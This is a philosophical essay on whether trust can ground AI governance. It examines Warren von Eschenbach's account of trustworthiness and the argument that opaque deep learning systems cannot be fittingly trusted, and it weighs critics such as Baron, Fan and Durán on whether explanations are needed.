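# Trust as a Normative Foundation for AI Governance: Von Eschenbach's Account and Its Critics

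## Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Governments, companies and philosophers often judge artificial intelligence (AI) systems by whether they deserve trust. The European Commission set out principles for "trustworthy AI" in 2019, and researchers have widely echoed them, as Durán and Pozzi (2025) note in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*. In 2021 the philosopher Warren von Eschenbach argued that trust is a moral relationship, that it requires insight into how and why a system acts, and that it should be placed in the people and institutions around the system as well as the system itself. Some critics argue that nobody can trust a machine. Others hold that any moral force trust has comes from other values, such as safety or fairness. Many of these critics don't mention von Eschenbach but attack a position he shares.

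Much of the disagreement is about what trust means, which philosophers were debating long before AI. For example, a woman sees her doctor about a mole. The doctor photographs it and runs the picture through a diagnostic AI tool, which gives a low probability of melanoma, and he tells her she doesn't need a biopsy. She is now depending on the camera, the software, the company that built the software, the doctor's eyesight, and the doctor himself.

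A year later the patient's mole turns out to be cancer. If the doctor examined it carefully and the software got a hard case wrong, she will be frightened and perhaps angry, but it would be odd to say that anyone betrayed her. If he never looked at the mole himself, or knew that the software did badly on skin like hers and did not tell her, she has good reason to feel betrayed by him. She may also feel somewhat betrayed by the software company if it hid poor test results, even though she had never heard of it. Philosophers disagree about whether the software could betray her.

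### Disappointment and betrayal

The usual test for trust is whether a person who is let down feels betrayed or only disappointed. To rely on something is to act on the expectation that it will perform, with no moral expectation. One need not be certain that it will. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* reports Richard Holton's view that relying on an event only means planning on it. If the event doesn't happen, the natural response is disappointment. Trust is reliance plus a further expectation of the trustee (the one who receives the trust), and the trustor (the one who gives it) feels a breach of that expectation as betrayal. Durán and Pozzi call this addition an "extra factor". For example, a patient who trusts her doctor expects him to know medicine and also to use it in her interest.

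People can keep relying on others after they stop trusting them. Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), which revived trust as a subject in moral philosophy, gives the example of a shop where someone has poisoned the food. Customers with nowhere else to go keep buying there, and count on other people's fear of the new security guards to keep the food safe. Appiah, in *Trust and Entrustment*, similarly separates the attitude of trust from entrustment, the act of handing something over. Entrustment without trust can be rational when the trustor can see whether the trustee has complied and can reward or punish him. A patient who has a low opinion of the doctor at the only clinic in town is in roughly this position if she lets him treat her but checks what he does.

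Trust also has a limited scope. Russell Hardin describes trust as a three-place relation, "A trusts B to do X", and Baier describes it as "A trusts B with valued thing C". A patient trusts her doctor to judge a mole, but not to mend her car. Within that scope a trustee normally has some discretion, and Baier points out that a trustee can fail by overstepping it. A babysitter who decides the nursery would look better purple, and paints it, has acted in an untrustworthy way however kind his intentions. Paul Faulkner rejects the three-place formula because infants trust their mothers with no particular task in mind, so he thinks plain "A trusts B" must come first. He may be right about infants, but the three-place formula fits dealings with doctors, companies and software well enough, because these nearly always involve a task.

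Some philosophers reject the idea that trust is "reliance plus something". Kelsall argues that treating trust as a kind of reliance cannot explain how people come to trust again after a betrayal. Coliva (2025), in *Hinge trust*, takes trust to be a more primitive stance, which people adopt before they can form any justified beliefs and which extends to objects and their own senses. Simpson (2023), in *Trust*, doubts that the word picks out any single attitude. The betrayal test also has exceptions. Parents sometimes lend a teenager the car half expecting him to abuse their trust, hoping to make him more responsible, and they may feel only disappointed, not betrayed, when he does. Still, the test distinguishes the patient's complaint against her doctor from her complaint against the camera, and most of the debate about AI takes the test for granted.

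### What trust adds to reliance

The factor that distinguishes trust from mere reliance has to exclude at least three cases. In the first, an example of Katherine Hawley's that appears in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, a shelf gives way under a vase. The vase's owner relied on the shelf but would be silly to feel betrayed by it. In the second, Immanuel Kant's neighbours relied on his regular habits to tell the time. Baier remarks that if he had slept in one morning, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down. In the third, a confidence trickster relies on his victim's kindness to get at her money, but he would have no grounds for feeling betrayed if she kept it.

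For Baier, to trust someone is to depend on their goodwill towards oneself and to accept the risk that it will run out. This distinguishes trust from relying on a shelf, which has no will, and from the way Kant's neighbours rely on a habit of his that has nothing to do with them. The trickster is a counterexample, because he depends on people's goodwill without trusting them. Other critics think goodwill is unnecessary, since people trust strangers without supposing that the strangers feel anything for them.

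Karen Jones tried to improve on this in 1996 with a definition that Cogley quotes in *Trust and the Trickster Problem*. She defines trust as optimism about the trustee's goodwill and competence in some domain, together with the expectation that the thought "she is counting on me" will move the trustee directly and favourably. People don't expect this of a shelf, and Kant's neighbours did not expect it of Kant, so neither case counts as trust. Cogley replaces optimism with belief, because one can hope that a person will do something without trusting him to do it. He then shows that even the revised definition would count a trickster, modelled on the fraudster Bernie Madoff, as trusting his victim. The trickster tells her that the deal will collapse without her money, and he fully expects the thought that he is counting on her to move her. If she refuses, he is untroubled and finds someone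 else. Cogley concludes that a trustor must also believe she is entitled to the other person's goodwill, and the trickster knows he is not entitled to his victim's.

By 2012 Jones had dropped goodwill from her account. Goodwill is too narrow if it means friendly feeling, and if it also covers honesty, conscientiousness and integrity, it means little more than "some good motive". *From Trust to Trustworthiness*, a draft of her 2012 article, defines B as trustworthy towards A in some domain if B is competent there and would take the fact that A is counting on her as a compelling reason to act. The reason need not be overriding, so an emergency can excuse her. A doctor may respond to that reason out of affection or conscientiousness. Fear does not qualify, because a frightened person is responding to the threat of punishment and would stop caring once the threat lifted. Madoff's victim may well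 be trustworthy in Jones's sense, which makes her easy to exploit. On the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's reading of Jones's later view as one about what people ought to do, Madoff does not trust her, because he merely predicts her response and does not think she owes it to him.

Hardin looks to the trustee's self-interest. The trustee wants the relationship to continue, so he has his own reasons to look after the trustor's interests, as a doctor does when he wants his patient to come back. This account excludes reliance on a shelf, which wants nothing, and the reliance of Kant's neighbours on him, since he had no stake in their clocks. It also excludes a trickster who exploits a stranger's pity for an afternoon, since she gains nothing by keeping him around. A trickster who spends years cultivating a client's friendship is harder to exclude, because the client may want to keep the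 friendship and he is counting on that. Jones also turns one of Hardin's examples against him. In *The Brothers Karamazov*, the merchant Trifonov and an army officer profit together from army funds until the officer's posting ends. Trifonov then keeps the money he has borrowed and denies there was ever an arrangement. He had served the officer's interests for as long as they coincided with his own, which looks like mere reliability.

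On Hawley's account, A trusts B to do X when A believes that B has a commitment to do X and relies on B to meet it, whatever B's motive. She gives the example of a colleague who always brings too much lunch and gives away the leftovers. Someone who eats them every day is relying on her, but if they have planned to eat together and she brings nothing, he can fairly expect an apology. The shelf and Kant made no commitments about vases or clocks, and the trickster's victim never committed herself to handing over her savings. If the trickster had talked her into a promise, Hawley would presumably have to say that a promise obtained by fraud creates no commitment. Her account probably handles these three cases best of the four, but it also faces counterexamples. Andrew Kirton describes a navy veteran whose ship had sunk, and who trusted the rescuers to ignore their commitment to save officers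 first, because the officers were in lifeboats while the enlisted men were struggling in the water. He felt betrayed when the rescuers saved the officers first.

These accounts differ on what the patient would have to find out. If Baier is right, she needs some reason to think that her doctor cares what happens to her. For Hardin, it is enough to know that he depends on keeping his patients. Hawley would have her ask what his profession commits him to and whether he does it, regardless of his feelings. Von Eschenbach requires a trustee to act on the trustor's behalf, so she would need reason to think that her doctor acts on hers.

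### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is easily confused with trustworthiness. Trust is an attitude of the trustor, whereas trustworthiness is whatever about the trustee makes trust deserved, whether or not anyone trusts them. Durán and Pozzi give the example of Zholia Alemi, whose patients very likely trusted her although she did not deserve it. She practised as a psychiatrist for more than twenty years without any medical qualification before a court found her guilty of fraud.

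Someone can also deserve trust without receiving it. Doctors in the United States use an algorithmic system called NarxCare to score how likely a patient is to misuse opioids. A patient may tell the truth about her pain and still be disbelieved because of her score or, in the kind of case the philosopher Miranda Fricker has studied, her race or gender. Here the patient is the trustee, and the doctor withholds the trust she deserves.

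Hawley (2020), in *How To Be Trustworthy*, describes trustworthiness as avoiding unfulfilled commitments, which does not require doing whatever people expect. She notes that trust can be an unwelcome imposition on someone who never agreed to it. People who resist it often get an unfair reputation for being untrustworthy. A patient with a cold may expect antibiotics, and some doctors over-prescribe for fear of breaching her trust, but a doctor who declines to prescribe them has broken no commitment.

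According to Jones, trust is correct when the trusted person is trustworthy, just as fear is correct when its object is dangerous. Here, "fitting trust" means trust that the trustor has good reason to give, whether or not the other person is trustworthy. Alemi's patients met her as a practising psychiatrist and saw no sign that anything was wrong, so their trust was arguably fitting even though she was not trustworthy. If someone trusts a trustworthy doctor because she likes his tie, her trust is correct but not fitting.

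Onora O'Neill, who gave the BBC's 2002 Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust*, argues that the aim should be well-placed trust, which goes to trustworthy people in the matters where they are trustworthy, and that more trust is not in itself an improvement. For example, checking Alemi's diploma would have helped her patients, while a campaign to raise public confidence in psychiatrists would have helped Alemi herself. Simpson defends a similar principle, that trust should normally follow the evidence, but admits that friendship strains it, as when a friend swears she is innocent and the evidence points to her guilt.

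Simpson also collects a large body of survey research in which people with high general trust report better health and live longer, and high-trust countries have faster growth and less corruption. These benefits may come from trustworthiness rather than from trust itself, so the findings don't necessarily support increasing trust alone. Respondents are asked whether most people can be trusted, and where most people are trustworthy, "yes" is an accurate answer.

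### Three meanings of "foundation"

Von Eschenbach does not explicitly say that trust is the foundation of AI governance, and the claim could mean three different things. Suppose a rule requires a clinic to tell a patient that software assessed her photograph.

Trust might be the goal of the rule. Lawmakers want patients to be able to trust diagnoses that doctors make with AI, and the rule is good if it helps achieve this.

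Trust might instead be a label for grouping the rules. Disclosure would then be listed with accuracy, privacy and human oversight under the heading "Trustworthy AI", and each item could be justified separately, without appealing to trust.

Trust might instead be the source of the rule's authority. The clinic would then owe the patient this information only because she trusts the clinic.

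## Von Eschenbach's definition of trustworthiness

Warren von Eschenbach is a philosopher who worked for nearly fourteen years at the University of Notre Dame, where he was the first managing director of its Technology Ethics Center, and is now president of the University of North Texas at Dallas, according to UNT Dallas' *President's Biography*. His account of trust comes from two texts. *Trust as a Public Virtue* (2019), a chapter in a book on civic virtue, discusses trust in society at large. *Transparency and the Black Box Problem: Why We Do Not Trust AI* (2021), an article, defines trustworthiness and applies the definition to deep learning, AI built on many-layered neural networks.

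### Less trust, more reliance

The 2019 chapter starts from a paradox. People in Western societies report less trust in institutions and technologies than they used to, yet they entrust more of their wellbeing and security to them. In an essay on the same theme for the magazine America, von Eschenbach cites the 2018 Edelman Trust Barometer, a survey for a marketing firm, in which citizens in almost two-thirds of the participating countries mostly distrusted governments, businesses, the media and non-governmental organisations. In the 2021 article he adds Edelman's figures for 2020. Trust in technology had fallen in 21 of 26 markets. Although people kept using more AI, fewer than half of respondents in the United States, Britain, Germany and France, among other countries, said they trusted it.

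The difference between trust and reliance explains how both trends can occur together. Someone whose employer pays wages only into a bank account has to use a bank, whatever she thinks of banks. Like the customers of the poisoned shop in Baier's example, she relies on it without trusting it. But this doesn't explain why anyone should mind the lack of trust, so long as the bank pays out on time.

Von Eschenbach argues that trust carries normative expectations, which are about how people ought to behave and not just how they will. He ties these expectations to collective identity, meaning that a community partly defines itself by the principles its members uphold. In the *America* essay he imagines a good Samaritan who stops to help a stranger and is robbed. People who hear about it are outraged, partly because strangers will now be less likely to stop for them, but also because the robbery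 violates norms they regard as their own. He interprets public anger at credit agencies' data breaches and at disinformation campaigns on social media in the same way, as a response to "violations of communal integrity". He therefore calls trust a public virtue, a quality that a community needs to function well, much as a person needs courage or honesty.

The Samaritan example does not quite establish that trust is itself an excellence, because one can condemn the robber for robbing and admire the Samaritan for his kindness without supposing that it is. The political scientist Margaret Levi wrote that trust is neither a virtue nor a vice. Cohen (2023) quotes her in *Trust as an intrinsic good, moral reason to trust* and takes the opposite view, that trust is worth pursuing apart from any benefit it brings. Von Eschenbach is close to Cohen when he calls trust a moral excellence, but many of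 his reasons concern what trust does for a community, such as making exchange and cooperation easier.

His appeal to collective identity also seems to assume that a community agrees on its norms. *Political Trust, Commitment and Responsiveness* (2019), an article in political theory, links trust to public norms too but treats those norms as contestable, which is probably more realistic. Two customers of the same bank may disagree about what it may do with their data, and each may think the other's view conflicts with the community's norms.

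### Competence is not enough

In the 2021 article, von Eschenbach points out that people call someone "trustworthy" in two ways. They may mean that it is fitting to trust her, given her competence, character, interests and record. Or they may mean that she responds well when someone trusts her, which is roughly Jones's 2012 definition. He bases his own definition on fittingness, because a trustor normally decides whether to trust someone before that person has any trust to respond to.

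Von Eschenbach reaches his definition in two stages. He first says that A trusts B with a task only if A judges B trustworthy, and that B counts as trustworthy if A has good grounds for thinking B competent at the task. He then considers a barista at a local coffee shop who fills orders quickly and accurately. A regular customer has plenty of evidence of her competence, but as far as drink orders go, trusting her is no different from relying on her. Good evidence of competence therefore cannot be what distinguishes trust from reliance. He thinks that people's dealings with technology are often like this too.

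Following Baier and Hardin, von Eschenbach says the barista case lacks vulnerability. A trustor is vulnerable to harm from the trustee, and expects the trustee to be aware of the trustor's interests and not to take advantage, even when the trustee could. Suppose instead that the customer has told the barista about his severe nut allergy. He now depends on her to use a clean jug even when the queue is long and nobody is watching. If she knows the risk and doesn't bother to use one, she has done something worse than get an order wrong.

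The second stage therefore adds that A must have good reason to believe that B "would act in A's behalf", which means acting in A's interest or for A's good, and not betraying A if the occasion arises. Von Eschenbach says this addition makes trust a moral concept. He describes it as a relationship of reciprocal duties, obligations and expectations, citing his 2019 chapter.

The wording defines trustworthiness by what the trustor has reason to believe. Taken literally, it oddly implies that even Zholia Alemi, the unqualified psychiatrist, was trustworthy, because her patients had good reason to think that she was competent and on their side. A more charitable reading is that von Eschenbach is defining fitting trust, and he does describe his subject as "trustworthiness as the fittingness of trust". This reading limits what he can conclude about AI. Even if a system is accurate and fair and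 its makers care about its users, trust in it may be unfitting simply because those users have no way to tell.

### The broker and the coal plants

Von Eschenbach uses the example of a broker to explain what acting on someone's behalf involves. A client gives her broker money to invest. She knows he is good at producing returns, and she has reason to believe he won't steal from her. She is also strongly committed to fighting climate change. The broker knowingly puts her money into fossil fuel companies or coal power plants and earns her the return he promised.

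Von Eschenbach thinks the client might still be justified in feeling betrayed, especially if the broker knew about her commitments. He concludes that a trustee must act consistently with the trustor's values, or at least not against them, and that those values must give the trustee some reason for what he does. How and why a trustee carries out a task therefore matter as much as whether he does it.

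The case supports the "how" much better than the "why". The client objects to how the broker made her money, which she could learn from a list of her holdings without knowing anything about his motives. To test whether motives matter by themselves, suppose the broker buys her shares in wind farms, but only because the wind fund pays him the largest commission. She gets her return by means she approves of. On Hawley's account she has no complaint, provided he has kept his commitments, while on Baier's she has been depending on goodwill he doesn't have. He also fails von Eschenbach's test, because her values were not among his reasons for acting. She has a practical reason to care about his motives as well, since the coal fund may pay him a larger commission next year.

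Competence concerns what the broker is able to do. A very able broker may know exactly how to avoid coal and not bother, so his client also needs some reason to think that he would. Someone might object that the case is still about competence, because perhaps the client's task for the broker was to earn a return without fossil fuels, and he failed at it. This works up to a point, since one can write any restriction on the means into the description of the task, but a broker who is able to do the task as described may still choose not to.

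Von Eschenbach adds that trust is not fitting if the trustee violates justice or the law. This can conflict with the demand to respect the trustor's values. If a client wants her broker to hide her money from the tax authorities, he cannot both respect her wishes and obey the law. Von Eschenbach doesn't say which comes first, though it would be strange to call an honest broker untrustworthy for refusing.

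### The argument about deep learning

Von Eschenbach does not number his premises, but his argument about deep learning has this structure:

1. It is fitting to trust someone or something to do a task only if the trustor has good reason to believe that the trustee is competent at the task and would act on the trustor's behalf.
2. The trustor has good reason to believe that the trustee would act on her behalf only if she has some insight into how and why the trustee acts.
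3. Deep learning systems withhold this insight from her.
4. Therefore, it is not fitting for her to trust them.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. The examples of the barista and the broker support premise 1. Some philosophers think only persons can be trustees, and they would say a neural network cannot act on anyone's behalf, however well people understand it. Von Eschenbach replies that this view is too simple, because people deal with AI in ethically significant ways and are vulnerable to it.

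The argument for premise 2 is that a client who doesn't know how her broker works or what he takes into account cannot tell whether he is respecting her values. Von Eschenbach requires only fairly modest insight. A patient deciding whether to trust her doctor needs to understand the reasons for his particular decision well enough to see that it is competent and takes her interests into account. She doesn't need to learn the biology of her disease, and a complete description of what goes on in the doctor's brain would not help her. For AI, computer scientists call this kind of insight into a particular decision "local interpretability", which means explaining one output rather than the logic of the whole system. Critics reply that a good track record might be enough without any such explanation, and *Who to Trust, How and Why* (2023) also objects that transparency reduces the need for trust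 because it gives people more control.

For premise 3, von Eschenbach's main example is Deep Patient, a neural network that researchers applied to twelve years of electronic medical records from 700,000 patients. He reports that it predicted future illnesses, including diabetes, schizophrenia and cancer, better than simpler algorithms or humans. But the researchers did not know how or why it reached its predictions, so they could not tell a patient which factors were contributing to her risk. This problem differs from commercial secrecy. A company can show outside experts an ordinary algorithm that it keeps secret, but even experts may be unable to understand a deep network because of its size and complexity.

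He qualifies this premise himself. Explainable AI, a family of techniques for making such systems easier to understand, gives some people some insight. Heatmapping, for instance, highlights the parts of an input that contributed most to the output. In 2021 he judged these techniques promising but limited "at least in their current state", and often too complex for non-specialists. So the argument applies to most users but not necessarily to every engineer, and better techniques could make premise 3 false.

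Von Eschenbach's conclusion is compatible with using deep learning. He accepts that Deep Patient may be more reliable than a doctor, and he thinks people can sometimes be justified in accepting the output of a black box. His solution is to change the trustee. A patient who cannot assess the software can ask whether to trust the socio-technical system that includes the software, her doctor, the hospital and the technicians. His premises about trust stay the same, but some of the trustees can now explain themselves.

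### Undeclared preferences

The broker case is less clear if the client never mentioned the climate. Von Eschenbach says that the broker invested "knowingly" and that the client's feeling of betrayal is justified "especially" if he was aware of her commitments. "Especially" suggests that her feeling might be somewhat justified even if he was unaware of them.

That seems too strong. If the broker had no idea that his client cared about avoiding coal, and no particular reason to ask, he has displeased her but hasn't betrayed her. Von Eschenbach's own explanation of vulnerability supports this, since it requires the trustee to be aware of the trustor's interests. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) points out that Jones's definition also requires the trustee to know that the trustor is relying on them. The broker knew that his client was counting on him for a return, but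 not that she was counting on him to avoid coal. Hawley would probably agree, because the broker made no commitment about coal.

Some cases fall between these two. The broker may have noticed a climate campaign badge on his client's coat and decided not to ask about it, because the answer might have ruled out a good investment. She never stated her preference, but she could fairly feel betrayed, since he avoided learning something he suspected would matter to her. A broker can also be at fault for not asking when brokers normally do, just as a surgeon who fails to ask about allergies can't excuse himself by saying the patient didn't mention them.

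The condition should therefore cover the values that a trustee knows or ought to have found out about, along with interests he can take for granted, such as not losing all the money. This matters for AI because people often tell a system nothing about what they value, as with the patient whose doctor photographed her mole. If acting on her behalf meant respecting all her private commitments, hardly any diagnostic software could do it. But von Eschenbach's AI examples involve interests that nearly everyone shares, such as effective treatment and equality before the law, so he could weaken his verdict on the broker without giving up his argument about deep learning.

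### Trust without a prior judgement

Von Eschenbach's definition also says that A trusts B *only if* A judges B to be trustworthy. A lot of everyday trust doesn't seem to involve this judgement. An essay in the New Statesman (2021) describes trusting as lowering the barrier of "monitoring, challenging and checking". The writer goes to a meeting at noon because their phone shows one, and buys whatever is on a shopping list shared with their spouse, often without remembering who added what. Appiah observes that trust in friends and family tends to rest on sentiment rather than evidence, although he thinks that trust still presupposes competence, and he would not trust his infant nephew with the car keys, however fond of him he was.

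Von Eschenbach allows for some exceptions, which he regards as untypical. People sometimes trust someone they know little about, either to find out what she can do or to encourage her to live up to that trust, as parents may when they lend a teenager the car. The shared shopping list, however, is a typical case, and it involves neither motive.

He could repair the definition by dropping the judgement and keeping the good reason. Trust would then be fitting only if the trustor *has* good reason to trust, whether or not she has thought about it. The writer with the phone could point to years of accurate reminders if asked. This repair is enough for the numbered argument, which is about when trust is fitting, not how people come to trust.

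The repair weakens his claim that many people don't trust AI because it is inscrutable. If people often trust without judging, their inability to understand a system need not stop them from trusting it. The Edelman surveys measure how many people distrust AI, but they don't show that opacity is the reason. Some may worry about their jobs or dislike the companies involved.

A more serious difficulty is that von Eschenbach writes in his *America* essay that people have an obligation to trust "unless presented with good reasons to do otherwise". This puts the burden on the person who wants to withhold trust, whereas in the 2021 article trust is fitting only once the trustor has good reason for it. If a hospital has just started using a new AI tool and a patient has no evidence about it either way, she should perhaps trust the hospital by the essay's standard, but her trust would not yet be fitting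 by the article's.

Perhaps the obligation holds only between members of a community, whose shared norms give them a standing reason to trust one another. Von Eschenbach writes in the essay about how people should "engage one another", and a neural network is not a member of a community. But hospitals and technology companies arguably are, and he says in the 2021 article that these institutions must earn people's trust. Alternatively, people might sometimes have a moral duty to trust without good evidence, as some think friends do. He does not discuss the conflict in the 2021 article.

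### How close he comes to the foundation thesis

Von Eschenbach's claims about AI are narrower than the thesis that trust is the foundation of AI governance. He claims that trust is a moral relationship, that it is fitting only when the trustee is competent and acts on the trustor's behalf, and that the trustor needs some insight to know whether both conditions hold. He also recommends that ethicists and practitioners look for ways to make socio-technical systems more trustworthy. This recommendation comes close to treating trust as a goal of governance, but it doesn't make trust the source of the rules' authority.

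He comes nearest to that stronger view at the end of the 2021 article, where he writes that trust has "the power to obligate" and gives people reasons to meet their obligations. This is plausible in many cases. If a patient sends a clinic a photograph on the understanding that only her doctor will see it, the clinic may owe her more care than it did before. But trust can create some duties without being the source of all duties, or even of the most important ones.

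In von Eschenbach's discussion of criminal justice, other values seem to come before trust. Several courts and probation offices use COMPAS, a commercial tool, to predict whether offenders will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that it wrongly rated black defendants as high risk much more often than white defendants, although later researchers questioned ProPublica's conclusions about racial bias. Von Eschenbach argues that equality and impartiality before the law are foundational principles of the justice system, and that people cannot be sure such algorithms are acting "on our collective behalf" without insight into them. The trustor here is the public, and the tool has to respect equality before the public can fittingly trust it. A defendant who trusts neither the court nor the software has the same right to equal treatment as one who trusts both. Von Eschenbach does not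 have to explain why, as he would if he claimed that all the rules for AI get their authority from trust.

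## Whether trust in AI requires explanations

Von Eschenbach's second premise was that a trustor needs some insight into how and why the trustee acts. The kind of insight matters, because even a perfect scan of a friend's brain would not show whether she will keep a secret. Von Eschenbach points out that complete knowledge of a neural network's inner workings would fall short in the same way.

### Reasons and mechanisms

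He therefore distinguishes why-explanations, which give the reasons for a decision, from descriptions of the mechanism that produced it. For the software that gave the patient's mole a low probability of melanoma, a description of the mechanism would list the numbers representing the pixels in her photograph and the millions of multiplications that turned them into a probability. It would be true and complete, but neither she nor her doctor could use it. A why-explanation might be that the mole is small, symmetrical and even in colour. Her doctor can assess that, and may notice, for instance, that it leaves out how much the mole has grown since the spring.

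Explanations also differ in scope, from local ones, which cover one output, to global ones, which cover the whole system. Scope is independent of whether an explanation gives reasons or describes a mechanism. For example, a full log of the calculations behind one patient's result is local but describes only the mechanism. Von Eschenbach asks for local why-explanations, which give the reasons for a particular output.

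An explanation of a single decision may be too little for some trustors. A patient having one mole checked has only one decision to assess, but a hospital considering buying the software wants to know how it will behave on thousands of new patients. One sensible decision is weak evidence of that. The hospital needs something closer to a global explanation, or else many test results.

### COMPAS and Deep Patient

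Von Eschenbach's two main cases are both black boxes, though for different reasons. People can see each system's inputs and outputs but cannot understand how it turns one into the other.

COMPAS, the commercial tool for predicting reoffending, was opaque because its owner kept the formula secret. In 2016, ProPublica found that COMPAS wrongly rated black defendants as high risk more often than white defendants, and wrongly rated white defendants as low risk more often than black defendants. After controlling for earlier crimes, later reoffending, age and gender, ProPublica found that black defendants were 45 percent more likely to get a higher risk score. Women were almost 20 percent more likely than men to get a high-risk score, although they commit relatively little crime.

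Von Eschenbach cites work from 2019 and 2020 that questioned ProPublica's conclusions about racial bias in COMPAS but found other serious problems that the tool's secrecy had hidden. He also cites a 2018 study suggesting that COMPAS was no fairer or more accurate than human judgement.

The COMPAS episode only partly supports von Eschenbach's view that trust requires insight. ProPublica compared the scores with what defendants later did, so the evidence that COMPAS treated people unequally came from its outputs, not from an explanation of any score. But those outputs could be interpreted in conflicting ways, and access to the formula would probably have helped settle which interpretation was right.

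Disclosure would not have helped with Deep Patient, because its creators could not explain its predictions. Miotto and colleagues, who described the network in 2016, gave it patients' earlier diagnoses, medications, laboratory results and procedures. They could not learn any medicine from it or tell a patient which of these factors had raised her risk.

Without an explanation, a patient lacks knowledge she could use to lower her risk. That is a real loss, but not obviously a loss of trust. Nearly every patient wants an accurate prediction, so it is hard to see how an accurate Deep Patient could fail to act on her behalf. COMPAS supports von Eschenbach's view better, because a tool could predict reoffending fairly well overall and still violate the equality the public expects of a court.

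### Heatmaps and surrogate models

Explainable AI often uses heatmaps to find reasons for an output without following the whole calculation. A typical method estimates how much the result would change if each pixel changed slightly, and colours the pixels accordingly. Suppose a heatmap of the patient's photograph highlights a ruler that her doctor had laid beside the mole. The doctor now knows that the software is responding to the ruler, probably because it has learned that doctors measure the moles that worry them.

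Following the philosopher Carlos Zednik, von Eschenbach says that a heatmap helps explain why the software reached its result when the highlighted parts together look like some familiar feature of the world, such as a ruler. If the colours fall on scattered patches of skin, the doctor knows which parts of the image the software was sensitive to but not why.

The other method is to build a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the black box. A well-known technique called LIME does this for one output at a time. It makes many slightly altered copies of the input, runs them all through the black box, and fits a simple model to the results. In symbols, LIME chooses the simple model *g* that minimises

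L(*f*, *g*, π) + Ω(*g*)

where *f* is the black box, π gives more weight to the copies that most resemble the original, L measures how badly *g* imitates *f* on those copies, and Ω is a penalty for complexity. If a system predicts that a patient has flu, LIME might report that sneezing and a headache counted for the prediction and that the absence of fatigue counted against it.

Some of these methods come close to what von Eschenbach wants. Durán and Pozzi describe one called Qualitative Input Influence, which measures how much each fact about a person affects a result. One system classified a 23-year-old man from Vietnam as having a low income, although he had $14,000 in capital gains and only 2.1 percent of people with gains above $10,000 fell into that class. He might well have suspected his origin was the reason, but the method's report showed that his marital status, relationship and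 education had mattered most.

Von Eschenbach nevertheless finds explainable AI insufficient. Simplifying an explanation for ordinary users risks misrepresenting the system. He also worries that a surrogate model may give people reason to trust the surrogate rather than the black box it is meant to explain. A similar problem arises when a device supports its answer by citing a reliable source, such as a medical reference book. The user then trusts the book, and trusts the device only by association. If a network has found something new, as Deep Patient may have done, there may be no such source to cite.

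Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, argue that the worry about surrogates leads to a regress. A surrogate is itself an algorithm and may be biased or leave out important variables, so someone has to show that it is transparent too. If that takes a second surrogate, the second will need a third. Durán and Pozzi conclude that a defender of transparency must either keep adding surrogates until she reaches a model that people can inspect directly, which is impractical, or take some surrogate on faith.

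The regress is less serious than it seems, because one can check a surrogate directly against the black box. A harder problem is that two models can agree for different reasons. For example, a lender's network might reject people because of their postcode, while a surrogate matches it on 99 applications out of 100 by using income, because income and postcode are correlated in that town. A rejected applicant who relied on the surrogate would wrongly conclude that her postcode played no part, though that is what she has most reason to object to. To catch the error, someone would have to test both models on applications from rich people in poor districts.

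There is also evidence that explanation methods disagree with each other. The blog post *explainable ai works but only when we dont need it* (2023) reports that two methods, LIME and SHAP, give very different explanations of the same prediction, and that small changes in training can alter the explanation a single method gives. A company that does not want to reveal why it refused a loan can therefore choose a convenient explanation that is faithful by some definition. Boge (2025) proposes robustness as a criterion, meaning that an explanation deserves more trust if different methods produce it. This is sensible, though methods that share a flaw could agree on a mistake. *Put it to the Test* (2025) argues that the outputs of explainable AI can give scientists real understanding if those outputs are testable. Patients, unlike laboratories, usually can't run such tests.

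### Baron, Fan and Robertson

Even if good explanations are hard to get, trust may not need them. In *Trust, Explainability and AI*, Baron (2025) disputes the common claim, shared by von Eschenbach, that trust in AI requires explainability. He argues that some kinds of trust require it but are unsuitable for AI, while the kinds that suit AI do not require it. He explains the argument step by step in a radio interview, Philosopher's Zone's *AI, reliability and trust* (2025).

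Baron first argues that people can rely on an AI system without an explanation of how it works. They can check a diagnostic system's accuracy without examining its inner workings, by comparing its diagnoses with the diseases patients turn out to have, in several countries and under varying conditions. He adds that the system need not be explainable even in principle. Suppose someone finds an alien device that suggests recipes, and over time it proves extremely good at matching her tastes. It seems fine for her to rely on it, although no human could say how it works. An explanation would make relying on it easier, but she doesn't need one.

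Baron then considers moderate kinds of trust. One is relying on something without questioning any longer whether to rely on it. People treat most of their technology this way, and Baron thinks a good record is reason enough to do so. Another is giving a system discretionary authority, roughly as one gives a lawyer power of attorney. Someone who trusts a system in this way expects it to work as it should, but if it fails, any moral blame falls on its makers, just as a driver whose car breaks down may blame the manufacturer.

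Strong kinds of trust involve goodwill or moral commitment. Someone who trusts a neighbour to feed her cat out of goodwill needs to understand why the neighbour does it, and Baron agrees that the same would hold for AI. But he thinks strong trust in current systems is a mistake, because they lack the kind of mind that goodwill requires. In his view, that leaves only moderate kinds of trust, which don't depend on explanations.

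Von Eschenbach could accept much of this. His notion of trust is strong, and Baron grants that strong trust requires insight. Both conclude that moral trust in a black box is not fitting, but for different reasons. Von Eschenbach thinks the trustor lacks evidence, which better tools might one day supply, whereas Baron thinks the system has no goodwill to find evidence of, so even a perfect explanation wouldn't help. Von Eschenbach would probably use "reliance" for what Baron calls moderate trust, and he too allows that people can be justified in accepting a black box's output.

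The disagreement is also partly substantive, because discretionary authority seems to need more insight than Baron allows. A client gives a lawyer power of attorney because he will face choices she did not foresee. She can learn something about how he will handle them from his past choices, but she would also want to know what principles he follows. The same goes for a system that makes decisions in her place, even if it has no mind and she could blame only its makers.

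Ning Fan replied to Baron in *Explainability Is Necessary for AI's Trustworthiness* (2025). According to Robertson's *AI, Trust and Reliability* (2025), Fan claims that unexplainable systems are not appropriate objects of trust because they are opaque. Robertson sides with Baron, arguing that the case for trusting such systems is stronger than Fan holds when their past performance provides a sound inductive basis for predicting their future performance.

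Fan's title refers to trustworthiness rather than trust, and the difference may matter because trustworthiness is a property of the trustee. An alien device that gives good recipes does so whether or not anyone can explain how it works, so it is hard to see how opacity alone could make it less trustworthy. Opacity can more easily make trust in the device unfitting, by leaving the user without good reason to trust it. Whether it does depends on how much the user can learn from the device's track record.

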